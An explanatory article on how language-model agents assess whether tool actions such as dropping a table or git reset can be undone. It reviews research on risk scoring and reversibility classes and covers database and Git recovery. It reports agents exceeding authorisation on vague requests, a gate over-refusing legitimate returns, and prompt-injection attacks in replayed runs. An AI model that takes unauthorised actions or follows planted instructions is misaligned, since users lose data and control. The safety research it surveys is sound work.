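# Teaching Language-Model Agents to Judge the Reversibility and Stakes of Tool Actions

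## What is an agent asked to judge before it uses a tool?

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. On its own it can only write. A language-model agent is a language model connected to other software, called tools, which can carry out instructions the model writes, such as to delete a file, send an email, or query a company's database. Each such instruction is a tool action, or tool call. Some tool actions are hard or impossible to undo, so an agent that works without a person checking every step has to estimate for itself, before it acts, whether the effect is reversible and how much harm a mistake would do.

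### The agent loop

Most agents work by the same cycle, called the agent loop. A program called the harness sends the user's request to the model, along with a list of available tools and how to call each one. The model then writes either a message to the user or a structured request to use a tool, such as "run this shell command". If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The cycle ends when the model writes a message without requesting a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

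Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes tool use as a contract: the developer specifies which operations exist, the model chooses when and how to call them, and the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run them. Because the model doesn't run the operations itself, the harness can be set to consult a person before running one. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe settings ranging from asking before every action to never asking, and they see practice moving toward fewer questions. When the harness doesn't ask, the model's own judgment is the only check on the action.

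What makes the judgment matter is the side effect, meaning a change that a tool call makes outside the conversation. Reading a file usually has none to speak of. Sending an email does, and so does overwriting a record. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which the company sets out how it wants its models to behave, gives a list of side effects that includes spending money, deleting a user's files, changing outside documents and widening someone's access to a system. It also includes a case that looks like mere reading: a web request whose address contains sensitive data, since whoever runs the website receives that data. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026; the main changes named in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern other matters.)

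If a written answer is wrong, the user can doubt it, check it or ask again, and harm usually follows only if somebody acts on it. For example, "DROP TABLE customers_old" is advice when it appears in an answer to a question about databases, but it deletes a table when an agent sends it in a call to a database tool. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that have to change course partway through a task, distinguishes the agent's own context from the state of the outside world. The context is everything the agent has read and written so far, and software can always roll it back by cutting the conversation off at an earlier point. The outside world can be rolled back only in part, depending on what the agent did to it.

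### How a model learns to use tools

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to behave as an assistant or agent. This second phase is called post-training, and most of it uses some mixture of the following methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good behaviour and adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce them. For an agent, an example is often the record of a whole task: the request, each tool call, each result and the closing message.

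Preference training starts with two or more responses to the same request. One might delete a table immediately, while another checks what is in it first. A person, or another model using written criteria, marks the better response, and training makes responses like it more likely and those like the rejected one less likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, usually in a practice environment, and a program or a grading model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the request through every tool call and result to the end. Training then makes the choices that led to high-scoring rollouts more likely.

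If the reward measures only whether the unwanted table is gone at the end of the rollout, an agent that checked the table's contents and an agent that guessed right receive the same score, so training does not favour the check. Ji and colleagues object to tests of agents on similar grounds, because a score for completion gives an agent credit for acting even when it deleted the wrong thing.

Training on tool use can be specific to particular tools. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of records of successful tasks that used its own standard tools, such as those for running shell commands and editing files, and that Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

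### The old customer table

In the running example, a user gives an agent access to a company's database and writes, "remove the old customer table". The agent lists the tables, finds `customers` and `customers_old`, and prepares to run `DROP TABLE customers_old`. In SQL, the language most business databases use, that command deletes a table and all its rows.

Removing the table could be a mistake even though the request is ordinary and the command matches its wording. The table might hold the only record of accounts the company closed before moving to a new system, or a monthly report might still read from it. The user may have had a different table in mind and forgotten that this one exists. Or the user may have wanted the rows moved out of the main database and kept somewhere cheaper.

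Ji and colleagues tested how agents respond to phrases like "the old one." Their benchmark has 69 routine tasks in software operations, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, each worded in 32 ways. The tools, the environment and the correct action stay the same across wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify the target and whether they place the work on a contained system or a shared one. They ran five combinations of agent and model with confirmation switched off. Of the runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% touched the wrong object, did more than the task needed, or both. These figures don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because only two of the 32 wordings state both the action and the target in full. They do show that these agents tended to choose one interpretation of a vague instruction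 and act on it.

The agent with the customer table has four broad choices.

It can run the command. This is the fastest option, and the right one if the table really is abandoned.

Because the loop lets the model make a call, read the result and think again, the agent can investigate before it changes anything. It can count the rows, find out when someone last wrote to the table, or search the company's code for the table's name. These checks take a little time and change nothing, but the agent can't query the database to find out what the user meant by "old".

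An agent can ask the user before it acts by ending its turn with a question and waiting for the reply. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* contains sample instructions for developers who want Claude Opus 4.6 to confirm risky steps, and it lists dropping a database table among the actions to ask about. But questions take up the user's attention, and OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train people to confirm everything. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. It's unclear from that figure alone whether nearly all of those actions were fine or many people had stopped reading the prompts.

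The agent can also decline, leave the table where it is and explain why. Declining has drawbacks too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and lists needless check-ins on simple agent tasks as a fault to avoid.

### Four judgments

Which choice is best depends on the answers to four questions, and people who write about agent safety often run them together:

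- Can the agent or its user undo the action?
- How bad would it be if the action were wrong?
- How likely is it to be wrong?
- Is the agent permitted to do it?

An agent has to judge whether an action is permitted separately from whether it can be undone. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional email. The user has plainly authorised both, yet both are hard to undo if the assistant picks the wrong items. OpenAI recommends showing the user the list before unsubscribing, and archiving the messages instead of deleting them. An action can also be easy to undo but forbidden. For example, if a database's owner tells an agent to change nothing in the live system before Monday, and on Saturday the agent renames customers_old to customers_archive, it has disobeyed the owner even though one command would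 restore the old name.

Whether an action can be undone also doesn't determine how much harm it does. If an agent deletes a scratch file that it made a minute ago and that nobody else has seen, the file may be gone for good, but nothing of value is lost. If the agent drops a table that the company's order system needs, a backup may restore every row, but the company still loses the orders that customers could not place in the meantime.

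The remaining pair is the chance of error and its cost. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a layer of software that sits between an agent and its tools and decides how much scrutiny each call should get. They start from two actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. One is a search, which is cheap to repeat, and the other is a money transfer that nobody can reverse. A safeguard that looks only at the agent's confidence treats them alike. Zhang and colleagues multiply instead. If $p$ is the probability that the action is wrong and $c$ the consequence if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected loss is

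$$r = p \times c.$$

Each way of handling the call, $m$, then has a total cost

$$J(m) = \gamma_m r + \lambda k(m) + \mu q(m),$$

where $\gamma_m$ is the share of the risk that remains after that kind of scrutiny, $k(m)$ is the computing it takes, $q(m)$ is the burden on the user, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much those two count. The layer picks the cheapest option available. Their menu is close to the agent's four choices: run the call, verify it, ask for clarification or approval, abstain, and in some cases try the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy where it can do no damage.

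The search and the transfer each have a 20% probability of error. In the simulator's nominal settings, verification leaves 42% of the risk and human approval leaves 4%. With a consequence of 0.1, the search has an expected loss of 0.02. Verifying it first would raise the total to about 0.03, so the search should simply run. With a consequence of 0.9, the transfer has an expected loss of 0.18 if it runs immediately, about 0.10 if it is verified first, and about 0.06 if it is sent to a person.

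In simulated tasks of 20 actions each, a safeguard that ranked calls only by their chance of error let a seriously harmful mistake through in 14.75% of tasks. The CASEL rule cut that to 7.02% with the same amount of computation. A simpler rule that ranked calls by $p \times c$ did slightly better, at 5.82%, though it sent more actions to a person, so most of the gain seems to come from considering consequences. Reversibility separately determines which safeguards are available, since a sandbox suits changes that the agent can undo and human approval suits those that it can't. When Zhang and colleagues removed that matching and left only verification, harmful mistakes got through in 15.53% of tasks. The simulations use assumed values for how well each kind of scrutiny works, so the results are a comparison of rules, not a forecast for real agents.

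Sources divide these questions differently. Anthropic lists the probability of harm, its severity, its breadth and whether the affected person consented as separate considerations, and treats reversibility as part of severity. Zhang and colleagues consider reversibility separately but count breaking a policy as a kind of error. Under their formula, an agent can therefore take a forbidden action if it would do almost no damage, which is an awkward result. If the action has a consequence of 0.02, its expected loss is 0.02 even when the agent is certain that it breaks the rules, the same as for the search, so the agent can go ahead.

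Permission is better treated as a limit on what an agent may do than as one factor to weigh against others. OpenAI wants its models to stay within the scope they have agreed with the user, even when going outside it seems to be in the user's interest. Anthropic goes further for payments, with a sample instruction that has Claude prepare a payment but never release it, even when a person says they have approved it. Having permission is not always enough, either. Anthropic does not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world, even when asked.

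In the customer table example, the agent's permission depends on whether it has identified the right table. The user authorised the deletion of the table they had in mind. If that was not customers_old, the agent has no permission to drop customers_old, and it cannot learn this by rereading the request.

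## When does an action count as reversible?

An agent that has found the right table still has to work out whether anyone could restore it. Researchers have defined "reversible" in several precise ways, and the same tool action can meet one definition but not another.

### Reverse plans

One exact definition comes from automated planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In classical planning a state is a complete list of facts, such as the location of every truck and package. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Write $a[s]$ for the state that follows when someone takes action $a$ in state $s$. The action is reversible in $s$ if some sequence of further actions $\pi$ leads back:

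$$\pi[a[s]] = s.$$

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general framework. Reversibility is uniform if the same sequence of actions undoes the original action in every state under consideration, and non-uniform if different states may need different sequences. It is universal if it holds in every state where the action is possible. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) studies the strictest form, which is both universal and uniform.

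Their example is a truck on one-way roads. The truck drives from A to B. If roads lead from B to C and from C to A, driving that loop undoes the move, wherever the packages are. If no route leads back to A, the move can't be undone. Now suppose a truck may enter only a free location. The loop then fails whenever another truck is parked at C, so that route reverses the move in some states but not in others. Chrpa and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild technical conditions, one reverse plan works in every state where the action is possible exactly when some reverse plan involves only facts in the action's own preconditions. Whether C is free is not among the preconditions for driving from A to B, so the route through C can't be relied on.

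In a database, renaming the table `customers_old` is uniformly reversible, because renaming it back works whatever rows it holds. Dropping the table is reversible by the non-uniform definition even if nobody has a record of the rows, because some sequence of commands would recreate the table and insert every row exactly as it was. But an agent can't pick that sequence without knowing what was in the table. If somebody made a backup just before the drop, a single restore command works whatever the rows were, so the drop is uniformly reversible across all the states in which such a backup exists.

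A tool resembles what planning researchers call an action schema, an action with blanks for the particular objects, and a tool call resembles the schema with the blanks filled in. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, notes that unloading undoes loading for any truck, package and location, so one check can settle the question for every instance. But it also proves that no algorithm can decide reversibility for every schema and every way of specifying the states. An algorithm can decide it when the list of objects is fixed, though the memory needed may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. All of this assumes a complete formal description of the environment, which an agent working in a company's email and payment accounts doesn't have.

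### Which states remain reachable

Reinforcement-learning researchers took up reversibility while studying side effects, the damage an agent does to things its reward leaves out. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast an agent that would break a vase by taking the shortest path across a room with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible acts would protect the vase but also forbid making the omelette, however high the reward for it.

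They propose a penalty instead. At each step the agent's reward shrinks by $\beta \cdot d$, where $d$ measures how far the current state is from a baseline state and $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. To measure $d$ they use reachability. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.35. With a discount of 1, the number of steps no longer matters, and reachability is the highest probability any policy has of ever reaching $y$.

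The obvious measure of damage is how unreachable the baseline has become, or $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ the baseline. Any irreversible act takes this straight to its maximum of 1. An agent that has broken one vase therefore has nothing more to lose by breaking ninety-nine others. Relative reachability is an average over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

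The penalty is the average loss in reachability across all $|S|$ states, comparing the current state with the baseline and counting any gains as zero. For example, a room with three vases has eight states, since each vase is either whole or broken. With a discount of 1 and the intact room as the baseline, an agent starting there can reach all eight. After breaking one vase, it can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After breaking all three, it can reach only one state, so the penalty is 7/8.

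The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent gains by preventing changes that other people make. In one test environment, a small grid with a conveyor belt, it takes a sushi dish off the belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent collects its reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks as it would have anyway. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing against the state that would exist had the agent skipped only its latest action, and by projecting both states forward to catch delayed effects. In their experiments, relative reachability with this baseline avoided the bad incentives they had identified, while the simpler unreachability measure failed to teach an agent not to push a box into a corner, whatever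 the baseline.

Relative reachability was tested in toy worlds with few states. Its formula also gives every state the same weight, so it measures how much an action reduces the set of reachable states, but not how much the lost states matter to people. The formula penalizes losing the states in which a scratch file exists as much as losing an equal number in which a customer's records exist.

### Restoration, compensation and disclosure

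A yes-or-no test of reversibility does not work well for cancelling a booking, which may cost the traveller a small fee, or for sending an email to the wrong person, which gives a stranger information. The earlier state is gone in both cases, but only the email is beyond any remedy. Writers on agents therefore separate restoration, which brings the earlier state back exactly, from compensation, which makes up for the action in some other way. Disclosure, where the harm lies in what an outsider now knows, needs its own category.

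Compensation is an old idea in database research, where a saga is a long transaction split into steps, each with a matching step that makes up for it if something later fails. *Revisable by Design* applies the idea to agents with four classes: actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that a further step can compensate for, and actions with no practical remedy. It calls the first class "idempotent" and defines it partly by the condition that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. That condition is too loose, since deleting a file also meets it.

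*Revisable by Design* classifies a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate software through its screens, gives the similar example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. Whether this classification is right depends on what was wrong with the message. A correction largely repairs the mistake if the agent gave a client the wrong meeting time, but if it sent the client another client's contract, a correction can't undo the disclosure.

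Tools for undoing an agent's own work don't help here either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes rolling back the agent's stored facts, offsetting the completed steps of a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer rollback of any kind, and the rarest kind undoes outside effects.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) has the most detailed classification for tools, with five classes and a suggested policy for each.

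| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, since the call changes no outside state | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches a state the user accepts as equivalent | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
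| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | No remedy exists, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act without explicit authorisation |

For exact restoration, the standard for R1, they set three conditions:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
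- The acting party can already write that state back, without another person stepping in.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose a backup holds every current row of `customers_old`, and nobody outside the company uses the table. Dropping the table is R1 if the agent's own account can restore the backup, and R3 if only an administrator can, although the data are just as safe. If no copy existed, the drop would be R4. This scheme takes into account who can undo the action, whereas the planning definition requires only that some sequence of commands would undo it.

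When a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class, and a call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. A call's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. Even a web request can leak data, so once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi assign R4 to any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where this rule would have paused for approval. In 29 runs, an attack using a planted instruction had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that asks before every write. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have added nine approval requests to the other rule's 1,895. All 11 extra catches depend on treating web requests as a possible way for data to leave, and the runs came from a single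 model.

### Scoring an undo sequence

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take up the planners' idea of a reverse plan and turn it into a number. A person who knows the tools, whom they call the curator, first writes down how each tool's effects can be undone. There are five relations, and each gives a step a score between 0 and 1:

- **Inverse.** Another tool exactly undoes the effect. The score is $w$, the curator's confidence in the entry.
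- **Bounded reversibility.** The tool can undo its own effect while some condition holds, as when an airline agent changes the number of bags on a reservation and can change it back. The score is $w$ if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Compensation.** A further call makes up for the effect but leaves a named loss, such as a fare difference after a change of flight. The score is $w \times (1 - w_{loss})$, where $w_{loss}$ is a weight for that kind of loss.
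- **Irreversible consumption.** The tool uses up something that nobody can replace, such as a single-use voucher. The score is 0.
- **External side effect.** The tool delivers something outside the system, for example an email. The score is 0.

When the agent proposes a change, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the record of earlier calls. It then works backward from the last proposed call, looking in the curator's entries for something that would undo each one. The resulting undo sequence $\pi$ scores as its weakest step:

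$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

If no complete sequence exists, or the score is below 0.80, POLAR replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal. It never runs the undo sequence or simulates the result, so a high score means only that the curator's entries indicate that the action can be undone, and those entries may be wrong.

Suppose an agent proposes to book a hotel room that the guest can cancel for a fee. If the curator gives the cancellation entry a confidence of 0.95 and the fee a loss weight of 0.10, the booking scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, and POLAR allows it. If the fee were higher, with a loss weight of 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the booking. Emailing the itinerary to a colleague scores 0 because an email is an external side effect. If the agent proposes the booking and the email together, the pair scores min(0.855, 0) = 0, and POLAR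 blocks both.

Taking the minimum means that ten such bookings score 0.855, the same as one, though the traveller could lose ten fees. POLAR adds up losses along a sequence, but it uses the total only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed. If the loss weight is the fee as a share of the price, a 10% fee on a single room counts the same as a 10% fee on a conference hotel.

### What the threshold blocked

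Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on tau-squared-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer by chatting and calling tools on a mock company's database. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of six models and three domains. The table shows the change in mean task reward with POLAR switched on, and each model's reward in the airline domain without it.

| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
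|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

Reward rose in eight of the eighteen combinations. In airline, it rose for the four weaker agents and fell for the two stronger ones. In retail, it fell in nearly every combination. Many runs with Llama and Gemini Flash-Lite ended in errors, so their figures are less reliable. When Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs that finished both with and without POLAR, Llama's small gain in retail disappeared.

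Refused returns and exchanges may explain why retail results suffered. With gpt-oss-120B as the agent, POLAR refused 150 calls to return delivered items and 103 to exchange them, because the curator had marked both tools as having external side effects. But when a customer asks a shop to take back a pair of shoes, the return is unlikely to be a mistake, and every refusal denies the customer what they asked for. Across all models and domains, POLAR refused 833 calls for having an external side effect, nearly half of its 1,745 refusals.

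Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for undo sequences. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues limited POLAR to exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so the gate refused almost every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes may do better just by making fewer changes overall.

The pass rate is also sensitive to the threshold. In a logged run, Kang and colleagues looked at airline decisions for which POLAR had at least one candidate undo sequence. At a threshold of 0.80, 36.6% passed. At 0.85, only 17.6% would have passed, and at 0.50 all of them would have. The researchers didn't measure in that run how changing the threshold would affect reward.

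Reward doesn't measure harm in any case, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody labelled the refused calls as harmful or harmless. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an idea of how much reward and harm can differ. It tests 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and compares every change an agent makes with a list of the changes the user authorised. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change, such as commenting on a linked internal ticket after replying to a customer. Many of these came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change before a clarifying question counted as unauthorised. On the clear requests the figure was 4.1%.

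Some of those unauthorised changes would easily pass a reversibility threshold, since an agent can often delete a stray comment. A threshold can therefore let through actions the user never asked for, as well as block ones the user wants. It doesn't account for permission, the probability of error or the size of the loss, the last two of which Zhang and colleagues multiply. Kang and colleagues also built a version of POLAR that asks the user to confirm instead of refusing, which seems a better fit for retail, but their surviving records don't allow a reliable comparison.

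### Three hard cases

An agent publishes a post on a company's public page, notices a mistake and deletes the post a minute later. If the state is the contents of the page, the deletion restores it exactly, so a planner would call the post reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme classes it as R4, because the agent meant to deliver the content to outsiders and some of them may have read it. Perhaps nobody did, but the agent has to choose a class before it posts, when it can't know that. Deleting somebody else's old post raises a different problem. Readers still know what they read, so reversibility depends on whether anyone kept a copy and whether the replies come back with it.

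Whether a refund reverses a payment depends on more than the balance. Suppose an agent pays $200 for the wrong course and the provider returns $180. The account holder has lost a known, bounded amount, so the payment is compensable, provided the refund terms were clear when the agent paid. If the provider decides each refund by hand, the payment is closer to R3. If no refund is available, the payment is irreversible, and both *Revisable by Design* and *Task-State Governance* list settled payments as their standard example of an irreversible action. Even a full refund may not restore the original state. If the refund took a week and a rent payment bounced in the meantime, returning the $200 doesn't undo the bounced payment. Waghmare and Sufi warn that the existence of a refund command doesn't show that all the consequences are bounded.

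The third case is a closed account whose name can be reclaimed. An agent tidying up unused services closes an old email account, having read that anyone can register the address again after 30 days. Reclaiming the address restores only the name. The stored messages may be gone, and *Task-State Governance* counts deleted account archives as irreversible. Some providers let the owner reopen the account with everything in it during a grace period, so the closure can be undone only during that period. Waghmare and Sufi would still place it no lower than R3, because they put all changes to access there, though they say this choice needs refinement. Their scheme also leaves room for dispute about effects that outsiders merely notice, such as a bounced message, which is one reason reviewers can disagree about a tool's class. Worse, if a stranger registers the address on the thirty-first day, the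 stranger will start receiving mail meant for the old owner.

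## Why can the same command be harmless in one place and ruinous in another?

Whether an action can be undone depends on the state of the system, who is trying to undo it, and when. For example, an owner who can reopen a closed email account during its grace period can't do so a day after the period ends, even though the same command closed it. Databases and version-control software illustrate this well because their manuals document what survives each command.

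### Dropping one table in five states

If the agent with the customer database confirms that `customers_old` is the table the user meant and then runs `DROP TABLE customers_old`, what the company loses depends on the state of the system at that moment.

| State | Way back | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside an open PostgreSQL transaction | The agent runs ROLLBACK | Nothing, though other users of the table have to wait in the meantime |
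| Committed, with a recent, tested snapshot | Someone restores the table from the snapshot | The time the restore takes, and any work that depended on the table until then |
| Committed, with a snapshot older than the latest writes | Someone restores the snapshot and re-enters newer rows from other records | Every later change that nobody recorded elsewhere |
| Committed, with the only backup on the same storage volume, which the agent deletes next | Someone copies the backup off before the volume goes; afterwards there is none | The table, its backup and everything else on the volume |
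| Committed, with no backup | People rebuild what they can from old reports and exports | Every row that nobody can reconstruct |

A transaction is a group of database commands that take effect together or not at all. BEGIN opens it, COMMIT makes its changes permanent and ROLLBACK cancels them. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a transaction can include DROP TABLE. In a mailing-list reply, *DDLs in Transactions...?*, Pritchard (2001) dropped a table, rolled back and could still query it. After a second drop and a COMMIT, the same query failed because the table no longer existed.

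A snapshot counts as tested only if someone has restored from it and checked the result. It also has to contain more than the table's rows, because dropping a table removes its indexes, triggers and constraints too, according to PostgreSQL's *DROP TABLE* manual page. With the CASCADE option, the command also removes any view (a saved query) that depends on the table, and the constraints that tie other tables to it. A spreadsheet export of the rows would not restore any of these.

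A snapshot's age matters only if the table has changed since the snapshot was taken. Say the company takes one at 2 a.m. and the agent drops `customers_old` at 3 p.m. If nobody has changed the table for a year, the snapshot is complete. If support staff use it to record refunds to former customers, and entered 40 that morning, the restored table will lack those 40. Some databases can also replay a log of every change up to the moment before the drop, but only if somebody set up log archiving beforehand.

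Dropping a table doesn't affect a backup stored on the same volume as the database, so anyone with access can still restore the table. If the agent then deletes the volume during the same cleanup, it deletes the backup too, and the table is lost. Each step can look acceptable alone, because the table has a backup when the agent drops it and nobody uses the database any more when the agent deletes the volume.

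*PERMANENCE*, a simulated environment for training agents, classifies an action by which copies of the data remain, using its own scale on which R5 is permanent loss. Dropping a table is R4 if a snapshot exists and R5 otherwise. Deleting a folder with `rm -rf` is R4 if a backup exists, and R5 if there is no backup, the trash is off and version control never tracked the files.

### Databases that commit at once

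A careful agent might open a transaction, drop the table, check that nothing else broke, and only then commit. This works in PostgreSQL, but in MySQL the second step destroys the table. MySQL commits DROP TABLE implicitly, making the change permanent without waiting for a COMMIT. MySQL's manual page *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* advises developers to keep statements like this out of their transactions.

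An agent might not notice that a rollback has failed to undo a change. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* shows a session in an old version of MySQL in which someone opened a transaction, created a table, inserted one row and rolled back. MySQL returned "Query OK" for the rollback, but the table and the row remained. Creating the table had already ended the transaction, so MySQL saved the row as soon as it was inserted. An agent that dropped a table in such a transaction and saw "Query OK" after its ROLLBACK could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the table had been restored.

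Knowing that the database is PostgreSQL isn't quite enough to tell whether a command can be rolled back. According to the wiki, PostgreSQL can't roll back adding or dropping a whole database. Lane (2023), replying to a question on a PostgreSQL mailing list, gives the general rule that commands which change a database's structure are transactional unless documented otherwise in their manual pages. YugabyteDB's *Transactional DDL* describes similar rollback as an early-access feature that is off by default.

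The tool between the agent and the database can also remove the option to roll back. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool for SQLite, a small database stored in a single file, and found that the tool commits each update before it returns a result. When they then sent a ROLLBACK, no transaction was open. An agent using such a tool sees the effect of its update only after the change is permanent.

### Committed and uncommitted work in Git

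Most software teams use Git to keep the history of their code. It saves snapshots of a project's files, called commits. A project folder can also contain uncommitted changes, files Git doesn't track, and files the team has told Git to ignore, such as build output. According to Git's documentation, people can almost always recover work they committed, but will probably never recover lost work that they hadn't committed.

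Two common clean-up commands illustrate it.

| What the folder contains | Effect of `git reset --hard` to an older commit | Effect of `git clean -fdx` |
|---|---|---|
| Commits newer than the chosen one | Removes them from the branch, but Git keeps them for a while | None |
| Uncommitted changes to a tracked file | Overwrites them for good | None |
| A new file that Git doesn't track | Usually none, but may overwrite it | Deletes it for good |
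| An ignored file | Usually none, but may overwrite it | Deletes it for good |

`git reset --hard` moves a branch, a named line of commits, back to an earlier point and makes the files match. Git's *Reset Demystified* describes the `--hard` option as one of very few ways to make Git destroy data, and Git's manual (2026) warns that it may overwrite untracked files.

In `git clean -fdx`, `-f` forces the deletion, `-d` includes folders and `-x` includes ignored files. According to Git's manual, `-x` can be used to remove build products. If the ignored files are all build products, the agent can recreate them in minutes. In another project, they might include a developer's local database or a file of passwords that the team deliberately kept out of Git, so Git has no copy to restore.

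Commits that a hard reset has removed from a branch are usually easy to find. Git keeps a private log, the reflog, of the commits the user has had checked out. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* gives an example in which a reset discards the two latest commits. The reflog lists the identifier of the last one, and creating a new branch at that identifier brings both back. Even if the reflog is deleted, `git fsck`, which checks the repository for damage, can list commits that no branch leads to.

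Recovery is harder when the damage is to a shared copy. Developers share commits by pushing them to a server. Git normally rejects a push that would discard commits already there, but the `--force` option turns that check off, and Git's manual warns that the server can lose commits as a result. *My guide to using the Git push command safely* describes a developer, Bob, who force-pushes from an out-of-date copy and wipes a colleague's changes from the shared branch. The team can still recover, since the colleague would normally have the commits on her own machine. Bob can't restore them alone if his copy never contained them. His reflog wouldn't help either, because, as *git reflog* explains, each machine keeps its own and never sends it to the server. An agent working in Bob's folder couldn't restore them either. Instead of `--force`, developers can use `--force-with-lease`, which refuses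 to overwrite a branch that someone else has changed.

### Closing a browser tab

To see how much unsubmitted text survives when an agent closes a browser tab, Waghmare and Sufi built a local web form with five editors and typed two sample drafts into each. Of the four plain text boxes, one saved nothing, one saved to storage that lasts only for the browser session, one saved every edit to the browser's lasting local storage, and one saved only the first edit there. The fifth was a rich-text editor that saved nothing. They ran 46 cases in Chromium, 46 in Firefox and 20 in Safari, and repeated them all.

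Opening the page's address again restored the full text only for the editor that saved every edit locally. In Chromium and Firefox, the browser's command for reopening a closed tab restored the final text in all four plain text boxes, even the one that saved nothing. In Safari, it did so only where the page had saved every edit. Neither method recovered anything from the rich-text editor in any of the three browsers. Restarting Chromium or Firefox erased text that had survived closing a tab, unless the page had saved it locally.

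Waghmare and Sufi tested Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the browser may not explain the difference in results. They also left out drafts that a website saves on its own server, as many email services do. Still, the same action by the agent led to anything from no loss to total loss. Their tool registry puts closing a tab in class R3, hard to recover, which is too strict for a form that saves every edit and arguably too lenient for the rich-text editor.

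### As time passes

Even in the same place, an action that someone could have undone yesterday may be permanent today because time has passed, other people have added work, or outsiders have learned something.

Time matters most where a system deletes old copies on a schedule. According to Git's manual, reflog entries expire after 90 days by default, or after 30 if they can't be reached from the current tip of the branch. The 30-day limit applies to commits discarded by a hard reset, so a user can easily recover them after a week, but after two months Git's routine clean-up may have removed them. Users can also set the limit to "now", which expires entries immediately, or "never", which keeps them indefinitely, according to Git's configuration guide. The same reset can therefore be safe in one repository and much riskier in another on the same machine.

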